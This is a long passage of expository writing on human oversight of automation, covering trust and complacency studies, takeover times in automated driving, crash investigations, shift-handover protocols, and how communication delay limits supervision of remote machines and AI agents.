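A pilot who has watched an autopilot hold altitude for a hundred hours knows a lot about its performance. If the pilot also understands its process, including that it gets its altitude from a pressure sensor that ice can block, they can recognise the conditions in which those hundred hours are no longer a guide. A pilot who knows only the performance record has to wait for a failure to find out.

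Lee and See also describe two ways trust can be specific. With high functional specificity, a person trusts one part of a machine and doubts another. With high temporal specificity, a person's trust changes from hour to hour as the machine's capability changes. An overseer whose trust is specific in neither way will trust the machine in general, even in situations where that trust is misplaced.

When people can see the results, those results seem to matter more to them than how much control they have. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, asked 24 people to guide a robot arm in the next room along a curved path on a screen. The software combined the person's command with the robot's own:

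*u* = γ*u*ᵣ + (1 − γ)*u*ₕ

Here *u* is the position sent to the arm, *u*ᵣ is the robot's command, *u*ₕ is the person's command, and γ is the robot's share of control. The main comparison was between γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, and the experimenters did not tell participants which setting they had.

At the higher setting, the average distance from the path fell from 2.16 cm to 0.83 cm. Participants reported more trust in the robot, although their share of the control fell from four-fifths to one-fifth. They also reported a lower workload, but a rhythm-tapping task and a pupil-based measure showed no clear drop in mental effort.

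The robot's command was the correct path, so giving it more control would almost certainly improve the result. People who strayed further from the path tended to report less trust (a correlation of −0.56). Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect comfort with better performance rather than greater trust in the robot. Because the controller was always highly accurate, the experiment could not show whether people would trust an inaccurate one too much. Participants also saw the arm's position and the target throughout each trial, whereas an overseer who is away may see only a summary.

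Trust can also grow with familiarity. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) had 20 people drive a simulated rescue robot. For half of them, the robot could itself switch between manual and autonomous driving. Over five trials, these operators came to trust the robot more and felt more strongly that they and the robot understood each other. The operators were also getting better at the task, so their growing trust may have been well founded. Determining whether it was would require comparing their answers to the trust questionnaire with a separate measure of what the robot could do.

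### What 200 clean runs can show

Suppose the developer with the billing program has let her coding agent work for 200 nights and found nothing wrong. How much trust has it earned? Let *p* be the chance that it fails on any one night, and assume for now that *p* never changes and the nights are independent.

Laplace's rule of succession estimates *p* by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It assumes that, before the first night, every value of *p* was equally likely. After 200 runs without a failure, the estimate is

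(0 + 1) / (200 + 2) = 1/202, or about 0.5 per cent.

She may also want to know how high *p* could be without making her record surprising. The chance of 200 clean nights is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.5 per cent. That value of *p* is the 95 per cent upper bound, and it is approximately three divided by the number of clean runs, here 3/200. The record is therefore compatible with a failure rate three times Laplace's estimate.

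Small nightly risks also add up. Under Laplace's assumptions, the chance of at least one failure in the next 200 nights is 200/401, or just under half, so she can be confident about tonight but not about another 200 clean nights.

None of this is overtrust. If she reads the agent's changes less closely than she did in the first week, the numbers support her. The weak point is the assumption that *p* never changes. Suppose the agent spent all 200 nights on small fixes, and she now starts asking it to move customer records to a new database. Neither 0.5 nor 1.5 per cent applies to this work, because none of the runs included it. If one night in ten now involves a database job, and the agent fails at one such job in five, the overall failure rate is

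0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.5%.

That is five times her estimate and well above her upper bound. She now overtrusts the agent because the task has changed, even though the agent is no worse and her trust in it has not increased.

A night counts as clean whenever she finds no failure, even if the agent failed and she missed it. If her checks catch only half of the agent's failures, the 1.5 per cent bound applies to the failures she would notice, and the bound for all failures is 3 per cent. If she checks less as her trust grows, she will catch an even smaller share, and each further clean night will be weaker evidence that the agent is reliable.

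### Whether missing a failure proves complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers had been too quick to call people complacent. In their view, missing a failure proves complacency only if the person checked less often than an optimal observer would have. An optimal observer has other work too and cannot look everywhere at once. Suppose a warning light stays on for ten seconds and the optimal schedule allows one glance at it every 40 seconds. Someone who follows that schedule perfectly will still miss three warnings out of four.

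The 1993 experiment does not meet this standard, because it inferred complacency from how many failures people detected. Its comparison group helps, because people whose automation alternated in reliability caught more failures while doing the same tasks, so catching more was possible. But that group may have looked at the automated task more than was worthwhile. Judging that would require a model of how best to divide attention among all the tasks.

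*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models how people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, so researchers can compare what people did with the strategy that has the lowest penalty. When the researchers applied it to existing data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time. If growing complacency had caused their poor monitoring, it should have got worse. This evidence against complacency depends on whether the model's penalties are right. The model also implies that the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, which is surprising because rarer failures would seem to justify fewer checks.

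Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used a similar life-support simulation and defined in advance which readings a person needed to see to verify each diagnosis. On average, participants opened 60 per cent of these readings. Those who later caught a wrong diagnosis had been opening 89 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for those who accepted it. Reichenbach and her co-authors used the same kind of measure.

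These two experiments meet part of Moray and Inagaki's standard, because they establish what a complete check would be and show that many people did less. But a complete check is not always the best use of time, particularly when an aid has been right nine times out of nine and other tasks are waiting. Of these studies, only the sampling model accounts for what people give up by checking, and its results count against the usual explanation that they are careless. There is therefore much stronger evidence that people check incompletely than that they are careless in doing so.

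### The crash in Tempe

One night in March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. The operator had been looking at a mobile phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the collision. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

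Investigators gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. They also criticised Uber for not adequately countering complacency among its operators. The company had earlier reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It could review recordings of its operators at work but rarely did.

The case clearly shows what the operator failed to do, but it is weaker evidence about why. People also look at phones in ordinary cars, so a single crash cannot show how much of the operator's distraction came from experience with a car that usually drove itself safely.

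### Exposing people to failures in training

Warning people is the easiest remedy, but the life-support experiments suggest that it is a weak one. Bahner and colleagues told all 24 of their engineering students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half of them then trained with an aid that worked perfectly. For the other half, the aid missed two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter made sure that they learned of both misses. The researchers excluded one student who did not follow instructions.

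In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and gave no alert for the tenth. Most of the students who had only been warned missed that fault, while most of those who had experienced silent failures in training caught it. The trained group had also opened more readings while everything seemed normal, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

| What went wrong in the test | Warning only | Had already met a failure |
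|---|---|---|
| First silent failure (Bahner and colleagues) | 80% missed it | 18.2% missed it |
| Second silent failure (same experiment) | 22.2% missed it | 18.2% missed it |
| Wrong diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | 20.4% accepted it | 4.5% accepted it |

By the second silent failure, the two groups performed almost equally well. The warned students had learned from one real miss roughly what the others had learned in training. In a working plant, learning from a missed failure could cost far more than a training session.

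The training had a narrow effect. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 per cent of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had met silent failures in training had learned to doubt the alarm but not the diagnosis. Bahner and her co-authors describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that found the reverse. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely while the alarm was silent. This is the functional specificity that Lee and See describe, so trainers have to demonstrate a failure of each function separately.

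The groups were small (18.2 per cent is two people out of 11), so the size of the effect is uncertain. Reichenbach's larger experiment supports the general finding. One wrong diagnosis at the start of the session reduced the number of people who accepted a later one from nine of 44 to two of 44. People who had seen the early failure also opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others. They kept checking more for the full two hours, even though their trust slowly recovered.

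This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that simple practice does not cure complacency. Practice with a machine that always works gives people more reason to trust it, but these students practised with one that failed. A trainer can demonstrate both kinds of failure in an afternoon when the aid only gives an alarm and a diagnosis. An AI agent can fail in ways nobody has listed, so a few demonstrations may leave its overseer alert to those failures but unprepared for others.

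### Varying reliability and returning tasks

The 1993 experiment suggests another remedy, which is to make the machine's reliability appear to vary. An organisation can do this without causing real failures by planting harmless faults. Some airport X-ray machines, for example, insert images of fictitious weapons into scans of real bags, then show the screener whether the image was a test. Someone who manages reviewers of AI-written code could plant known errors in the same way, as long as they keep a record reliable enough to ensure that every error is removed afterwards.

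Designers can also give the person the task back for a while. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy reported in 1996 that when people did an automated monitoring task by hand for ten minutes, they caught more of the automation's failures after it resumed. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation of an operator that reproduces this benefit, along with the basic complacency effect and the effect of variable reliability. The simulation shows that one mechanism could produce all three results, but not that people work that way.

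Returning a task in this way is one form of adaptive automation, in which the degree of automation changes during operation in response to conditions such as poor performance or high workload. In *Adaptive Automation*, a research review for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and helped operators understand the automation. It also helped them recognise and recover from failures, though the research on this is limited. The systems worked better when they followed the same etiquette as human crew members.

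A system triggered by high workload will normally take over more tasks when the operator is busiest. That brings relief, but the 1993 participants stopped catching failures when other work competed for their attention. To counter complacency, the system would have to hand a task back at a quieter moment, when the operator may see no need for it.

Designers can also make the machine's workings easier to see. According to a slide presentation hosted by NASA, more automation brings greater problems when it fails, but transparency could reduce those problems without losing the benefits. A clearer display can help busy operators check faster, but only if they look at it.

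An absent overseer cannot take a task back overnight, but she can schedule one for the daytime. The developer might fix one billing fault in 20 herself before looking at the agent's answer, then compare the two. She would keep some of her skill and get a measurement of the agent that does not depend on its own report. She should choose a disproportionate share of unfamiliar jobs, because she has learned very little from 200 nights of small fixes about how the agent handles them.

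## Handing control back to a person

Many handovers happen at a moment nobody chose, because the machine reaches a situation it cannot handle and a person has to take over. Researchers have measured these handovers most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves part of the time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control.

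A takeover that begins with a request has seven steps, and each can fail in its own way:

1. The machine detects that it has reached a limit. A car that mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking detects nothing and drives on.
2. It signals. In the few experiments that compared them, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual signal, as Zhang and colleagues found.
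3. The person notices the signal. Someone who is asleep may not, and someone who has heard many false alarms may ignore it.
4. The person drops the other task. Holding a phone or tablet adds about 1.3 seconds on average.
5. The person rebuilds situation awareness. A driver may stare at the hazard ahead and miss the car alongside.
6. The person decides what to do. A hurried driver may brake hard when changing lanes would be safer.
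7. The person acts. Too much steering can turn a good decision into a skid.

These steps overlap, and a driver can complete the last one, at least physically, before finishing the fifth.

### Who starts the handover

*Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) classifies transfers of control by whether the transfer is necessary, who starts it, and who is in control afterwards. The most dangerous kind is a necessary transfer that the car starts and the driver has to complete.

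Handovers differ in how much warning is possible. A car following a route can warn the driver long before it leaves the motorway, but it may be unable to warn of a slow vehicle until its sensors detect it. In a simulator experiment at the University of Iowa, reported in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues (2017) gave drivers 30 seconds' notice of a planned exit but only five or ten seconds' notice of a slow vehicle.

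When the person starts the handover, there may be no signal, and the driver must first notice that the car is about to make a mistake. The safety operator in Tempe had this job. There is much less evidence about this kind of handover than about those the machine requests. Of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, 486 came from experiments with a takeover request.

### Why level 3 depends on this transfer

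The engineering association SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film but must take over on request. At level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe stop without the driver's help.

Level 3 therefore lets drivers fall out of the loop and relies on them to return to it within seconds. The driver has to respond within the time budget (*T* in the notation introduced earlier), which is the time between the request and the point where the car reaches its limit.

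Giving the driver more time to take over requires sensors with a longer range. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 33 metres a second, so its sensors have to recognise an obstacle 167 metres away to give five seconds' warning and 233 metres away to give seven. If the driver does not respond, the car needs a fallback state. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins to stop by itself.

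### How much time drivers need

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared time budgets of five and seven seconds in a BMW driving simulator. Thirty-two BMW employees rode along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while doing a visual search task on a screen. The experimenters had told them that the automation was flawless and that they did not need to watch the road. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed a crash ahead, and the takeover request sounded at the same moment. The middle lane was free, so participants could steer into it or brake. Another group drove the same route by hand and received no warning sound.

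| | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | By hand, 5 s | By hand, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s | – | – |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s | – | – |
| Average acceleration (m/s²) | 6.81 | 5.67 | 2.89 | 1.78 |

People given seven seconds to take over waited longer before they acted than those given five, but still had more time left for the manoeuvre. Three people in the five-second group stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder when they didn't need to. People coming out of automation produced two to three times as much acceleration as those who had been driving all along, so their manoeuvres were harsher and brought the tyres closer to losing grip. Only a minority in either automated group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so some of these successful takeovers could have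 ended in a collision if a car had been in the blind spot.

The difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment is much better evidence that automation made the manoeuvre rougher than that two more seconds made it smoother. Even the comparison with manual driving is based on 13 people.

The average takeover time in the meta-analysis was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they used about a third of it. In experiments that compared two time budgets directly, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had the longer budget. Takeover time therefore reflects how long drivers thought they had as well as how fast they could move. Zhang and colleagues call for research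 that separates ability from motivation.

They also found that people took over about a second faster the second time. A driver whose car asks for help twice a year will take closer to the first-time average, and may be even slower, because participants in an experiment expect something to happen. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control when nothing was urgent. The drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the automation until the vehicle prompted them to take over. They took substantially longer than earlier studies had reported, and those who were reading were slower and had more variable times. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*.

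Because takeover times vary this much, the average is a poor guide for designers. If the time budget is long enough for 99 takeovers in 100, a fleet that makes 100,000 takeover requests a day will still have about 1,000 late responses. Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer (a correlation of 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver tends to slow the slowest drivers even more.

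It might seem safest to give everyone plenty of time, but Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, argue that budgets can also be too long. In their review of 100 articles, they warn that a driver who gets a very early request, and sees nothing wrong, may treat it as a false alarm. They propose a budget that adapts to the driver and the traffic:

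time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, using the time budgets that earlier researchers recommended. On average, then, the driver first brakes or steers less than a third of the way through the recommended time.

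The recommended time budgets may still be too short. In eight of the 11 studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested, or more. Several studies compared only two budgets, such as four and seven seconds, so they could not have found the point where extra time stops helping. An adaptive budget also requires the car to predict how slowly a particular driver will take over, and measures of a driver's mental state are still experimental.

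### Hands on the wheel before the scene makes sense

In one of Lu's experiments, 34 people watched traffic videos of one to 20 seconds and then placed the cars they remembered on a diagram. Their sense of how many cars were around them improved with longer videos and levelled off between seven and 12 seconds. In a second experiment, some videos ended with a car stopping in the viewer's lane, and 32 viewers had to choose what to do. After nine seconds of watching, they chose correctly only 75 per cent of the time.

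The average driver in the meta-analysis took over long before nine seconds. A driver who grips the wheel after two or three seconds probably has an incomplete picture of the traffic, although watching a video differs from driving, and people may be able to act on things they cannot reproduce on a diagram.

In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) studied takeovers in which a nearby car was hidden in the driver's blind spot. They tested 118 drivers aged 20 to 60 in a simulator and analysed data from 113. A stationary vehicle blocked the lane eight seconds ahead, and two faster cars were approaching in the next lane. Three seconds after the takeover request, the first of these cars entered the blind spot. Drivers then had to remember where it was from an earlier mirror check, or guess if they had not made one.

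The researchers also gave the drivers a series of mental tests to see which predicted who would avoid a collision. Memory for locations was the most important predictor, followed by hand-eye coordination and annual mileage. Drivers who were better at suppressing distractions did worse, possibly because they had concentrated harder on the text they were reading before the request. The best model classified 70.8 per cent of drivers correctly. This is a modest result, because if drivers collided as often as in the earlier experiment from which the scenario came, predicting a collision for everyone would be right 59 per cent of the time.

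Drivers also need time to regain steady control of the car. Schwarz and colleagues had 20 people take over from an automated car while they were answering trivia questions on a tablet. Their driving returned to normal between 15 and 25 seconds after they physically took over.

Drivers woken from sleep show even more clearly that a fast takeover can be a poor one. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, studied 24 people who slept in a simulated car and woke to a request to take over within 30 seconds. Those who woke from deeper sleep made more driving errors, but the clearest increase in takeover time came after the lightest sleep. Measuring only how fast people pressed the button would have missed the worst effect of deep sleep. After waking, participants' brain activity still had features of sleep, while their hearts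 beat faster than when they had stayed awake, perhaps from the stress of having to act at once.

Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking, and seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed. Investigators identified sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, as the main cause.

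One remedy is to have people start looking before they need to act. Lu tested this with 41 drivers whose simulated car was approaching a zebra crossing. In one condition, the car prompted them to watch the road 12 seconds before the crossing and issued a takeover request only if pedestrians stepped out. Drivers performed better with this earlier prompt than with a takeover request alone, and they reported less workload and more trust. The method works for places that are on a map, but it cannot help with hazards the car has not predicted.

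### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the next four and a half minutes in its 2012 final report.

The early steps of the handover worked. The system detected the disagreement and sounded a warning, and the co-pilot who was flying announced within seconds that he had the controls. He then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to almost 38,000 feet, losing speed until it stalled, meaning that the wings could no longer hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The crew never recognised the stall, even though a warning sounded for almost a minute, and all 228 people on board died.

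The airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute, but by the time they were correct again, the pilots had a much worse problem than the one that had disconnected the autopilot. The displays were also hard to interpret. When the measured speed became very low, the computer treated it as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to set it off.

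The captain had been resting and returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. His colleagues told him they had lost control and did not understand what was happening, so neither could give him the briefing he needed.

Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and flown on safely, so the abrupt return of control cannot explain the crash by itself. The BEA also cited the co-pilots' lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

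### Confusion about who is in control

The two pilots of an A330 steer with separate sticks that do not move together, so neither can feel what the other is doing. As flight 447 fell, the co-pilot in the left seat said that he was taking the controls. The other co-pilot took them back almost immediately, without saying so. To prevent this, flying instructors teach a spoken exchange in which one pilot hands over the controls, the other confirms having them, and the first acknowledges the confirmation.

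Cars have no such exchange, and a driver can change which tasks the automation handles by touching a pedal. In the simulator that Gold and colleagues used, steering or braking switched off all the automation. In another design, braking might cancel only the speed control and leave the steering on. A driver who expects the second design but has the first may brake before a bend without realising that they now have to steer.

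Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, observed people on the road in a car with several levels of automation and found that they were confused about which mode it was in. She then ran an online survey asking who would perform each driving task after a driver intervened. In certain scenarios no single answer dominated, so designers cannot rely on a shared assumption, and the car has to make clear who is performing each task.

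### What shift workers tell each other

Hospitals, control rooms and air traffic centres transfer responsibility every day between people, and many of them use a fixed structure. The details vary, but the information falls into four groups:

| | Hospital doctor | Air traffic controller | Power station operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | How ill each patient is | Aircraft, weather, working equipment | Key readings, readiness of safety systems |
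| Recent changes | New treatment and test results | Changed routes or closed airspace | Maintenance during the shift |
| Open problems | Tasks still to do | Requests that await an answer | Equipment out of service, and for how long |
| What to expect | What could go wrong, and what to do then | Traffic on its way | Tests and changes in output |

Omitting one item from a handover can be disastrous. On the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha in 1988, the day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift did not know this, and the control panel did not show it, so they started the pump when another one failed. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died.

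In *Designing Interactions in Automated Vehicles*, Clark (2020) reviewed 19 handover techniques from high-risk shift work before designing a voice assistant for handovers in cars. The techniques include standard protocols, face-to-face conversation in which both sides can ask questions, and preparation.

The best-known evidence that structured handovers help comes from medicine. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) studied children's wards at nine North American hospitals. Doctors adopted I-PASS, which covers illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, and situation awareness with contingency plans. It ends with synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor summarises the information aloud. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries fell from 4.7 to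 3.3. Handovers took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements could have contributed. The programme also included training and a campaign to win over staff, so the effect of the five-part structure can't be isolated.

Handovers also lose less information when it is written down. In *An experimental comparison of handover methods* (2007), Bhabra and colleagues passed information about 12 invented patients through five successive handovers. Only 2.5 per cent of it was retained when people relied on speech, 85.5 per cent when they took notes, and 99 per cent when they had a printed sheet.

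### From seconds at the wheel to hours of unseen work

The driving studies measure takeovers that last seconds, by people sitting at the controls. A driver can see almost everything they need to know through the windows and in the mirrors, and what the car did an hour ago hardly matters.

The developer whose coding agent stops at three in the morning with a question about rounding invoices has a different problem. She doesn't know the current state of the billing program, because it depends on what the agent did after she went to bed. If the agent took 400 actions and she spends ten seconds on each, skimming the log will take her 67 minutes. Her takeover time, in the sense used for cars, could still be a few seconds, because she only has to type an answer.

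Someone woken by an agent's question has an advantage over a driver taking back control of a car, because the agent can usually wait. She can take 20 minutes to wake up fully, or leave the question until breakfast. The driving experiments don't show how long she needs to understand the work well enough to answer, because their participants never had to reconstruct hours of someone else's decisions.

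Shift handovers are a closer match in this respect, and an agent could leave a note with the same four kinds of information. But the agent would be writing the note about its own work. When an incoming doctor repeats the plan aloud, a colleague can correct a misunderstanding or remember something that was left out. If the agent has misread the company's rounding rule, the developer can repeat the note accurately and still not discover the error.

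## How communication delay changes supervision and handover

A developer who doesn't understand her agent's note in the morning can ask the agent about it and get an answer within seconds. If the machine is near Mars, the answer can take three-quarters of an hour, and the machine may have moved on to something else by then. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began measuring how delay affects an operator in the early 1960s, using a simple mechanical hand and delays of a few seconds.

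### Move and wait

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) asked people to guide a remote gripper to a small block and grasp it while the gripper responded up to 3.2 seconds late. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators cope with such a delay, without being told to, by moving the hand a short distance, stopping until they can see the result, and then moving again. Someone who keeps moving while watching a delayed picture goes on correcting an error that is already gone, and overshoots.

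Operators used this move-and-wait strategy so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take with a delay from measurements made without one. In simplified form, and in the notation used earlier,

completion time = *t*₀ + *N*(2*d* + *r*).

Here *t*₀ is the time the task takes without delay, *N* is the number of times the operator makes a move and then stops to look, *d* is the one-way delay and *r* is the operator's reaction time. Suppose picking up a block takes ten seconds without delay and requires six moves, and *r* is 0.2 seconds. With a round trip of 3.5 seconds, the task takes 10 + 6 × 3.7 = 32.2 seconds. With a round trip of 44 minutes, about the longest for Mars, it takes four hours and 24 minutes, nearly all of it waiting.

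Ferrell's mechanical hand could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with a mechanical arm that copied the operator's arm and hand movements. He threaded one video tape through two recorders placed 26 inches apart, so that the operator saw everything 3.5 seconds late. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate over a peg. Completion time rose in a straight line with the number of waits, and the delay most affected the final positioning, which needed the most precision. The sample was very small, but the result matches Ferrell's.

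People can tolerate less delay when their own movements have to closely follow what is happening at the other end. *Human-in-the-Loop Operations over Time Delay*, by Rader, Reagan and colleagues, reports that remote surgery stopped being possible at a delay of about one second in NASA's tests in an undersea habitat. But experts who talked untrained people through an ultrasound scan still got usable images with a delay of 2.5 seconds each way, according to Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025) in *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research*. The expert's advice could arrive late because the person holding the probe made the fine adjustments on the spot.

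Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed giving a computer the same job as the person holding the probe. This kind of supervisory control reduces the number of waits, although nobody can shorten the delay to another planet. If the operator can send one instruction, "pick up the block", and the machine makes all six moves itself, the Mars task needs one wait instead of six and takes about 44 minutes.

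*Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993) reviews another remedy, the predictive display. It uses a computer model to show the operator immediately what the remote arm should be doing, so the operator can make several moves before waiting. Both remedies save time by letting more happen between checks, so a bad instruction or an inaccurate model does more damage before anyone notices.

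### The time a remote intervention takes

Suppose an AI agent maintains equipment on Mars, takes one action every ten seconds and reports each one to Earth. The delay can reach 22 minutes each way, according to Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, in *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*. If the agent makes a mistake, its report takes 22 minutes to arrive. The overseer takes ten minutes to understand the report and decide what to do, and the order to stop takes another 22 minutes:

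*d* + *r* + *d* = 22 + 10 + 22 = 54 minutes.

In that time the agent takes 324 actions. It takes 132 of them before anyone on Earth can know about the mistake, 60 while the overseer decides, and 132 while the order is on its way.

The delay is much shorter when Mars is close, at about three minutes each way according to Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues in *Autonomous Mission Operations*. Parisi and colleagues expected a delay of up to seven seconds each way on NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon, including relay and processing time.

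| Where the agent is | One-way delay | Time until it stops | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same building | None | 10 min | 60 |
| On the Moon | 7 s | 10 min 14 s | 61 |
| On Mars, when close | 3 min | 16 min | 96 |
| On Mars, when far away | 22 min | 54 min | 324 |

Faster decisions help a great deal on the Moon but much less on Mars, where even an overseer who answered instantly would let 264 actions through. These figures apply only if the overseer recognises the mistake from the first report, and every extra hour it takes to notice adds 360 actions. An agent working at this pace would take 2,880 actions while a developer slept for eight hours, more than it would take during the communication delay with Mars.

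Communication delay limits the overseer's veto at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the machine announces an action and carries it out unless the person stops it. If the machine waits for a time *W* before acting, the overseer has *W* − 2*d* to decide. When Mars is far enough away that the round-trip delay 2*d* is 44 minutes, an overseer on Earth who needs ten minutes to decide cannot stop a machine that waits less than 54 minutes. If the machine waits 30 minutes, it acts 14 minutes before an instant refusal could arrive. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and none of the space studies described below tested it.

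A fixed waiting time is especially risky because the distance to Mars keeps changing. When Mars is close, a 30-minute wait leaves the overseer 24 minutes to decide, but when Mars is far away it leaves no time. Calculating the wait from the current delay would be safer but slow, since a machine that waited 54 minutes before every action could take only 26 actions a day. In practice, the overseer would have to review whole plans instead of single actions, and the machine would need limits on how far it could depart from those plans.

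An order to stop can also do harm if it arrives late, because the machine may be halfway through something it needs to finish. Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space-robotics professionals in November 2023 for *Robot, Take the Joystick*. One said their company let people abort an operation to increase trust in the system, although an abort at the wrong moment could make the situation more dangerous. Another described a mission with a lag of an hour or more and operations that lasted only minutes, so the spacecraft had to do everything itself. These are the opinions of five people, most of them managers or executives, but the first remark points to a real design problem, since a stop button can reassure people without making them safer.

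### Handing over across a delay

An overseer on Earth cannot take the controls of a machine on Mars the way a driver takes the wheel, because the communication delay would apply to every correction. The overseer can take over a decision, such as whether to abandon a drilling site, but the machine still has to carry it out.

Even this transfer is slow if both sides must confirm it. With a delay of 22 minutes per message, the three-part exchange that pilots use to hand over the controls would take 66 minutes, and for much of that time neither side could be sure they agreed on who was in control. They would need a rule set in advance, for example that the machine stays in charge until it receives the overseer's confirmation.

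The overseer's information is also out of date. Rader and colleagues, who collected lessons from NASA's simulated missions, warn that the crew and mission control can quickly come to understand a fast-changing situation differently. An overseer who sends the instruction "open the valve" is responding to a tank reading that is 22 minutes old, and the instruction will take another 22 minutes to arrive. One remedy is to attach a condition, such as "if the tank is still less than half full", so that the machine can discard an instruction that no longer applies. This works only if the overseer thought of the right condition.

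People can judge whether a message still applies without a written condition. Karasinski and colleagues interviewed participants from HERA, a habitat in Houston where NASA simulates long missions, and learned that crews ignored messages from mission control that were outdated or irrelevant to what they were doing. This is sensible when the crew is right about which messages no longer matter. A machine that could ignore its overseer's orders on the same grounds would need a very reliable way to identify which orders were outdated or irrelevant.

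### How crews cope with delay

Most studies of space crews working under communication delay took place on Earth. NEEMO is a series of NASA missions in an undersea habitat off Florida. Mars-500, a programme of simulated Mars flights in a sealed facility in Moscow, included a 105-day trial. Frank and colleagues ran the Autonomous Mission Operations tests in 2012 in a mock-up of a deep-space habitat.

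| Study | Participants | One-way delay | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEEMO 14 | Crew of six | 20 minutes, with contact twice a day | Exploration tasks, half of the mission with delay |
| NEEMO 16 | Crew of six | 50 seconds, and 5 and 10 minutes in simulated emergencies | Practice for a mission to an asteroid |
| Autonomous Mission Operations | Four crews of four, and eight mission-control posts | 50 and 300 seconds | A two-hour schedule, often with a breakdown or a medical emergency |
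| Space Station | Three astronauts and 18 mission-control staff | 50 seconds | Ten tasks, four of them with delay |
| Mars-500, 105-day trial | Crew of six | 20 minutes | Life and work in isolation |

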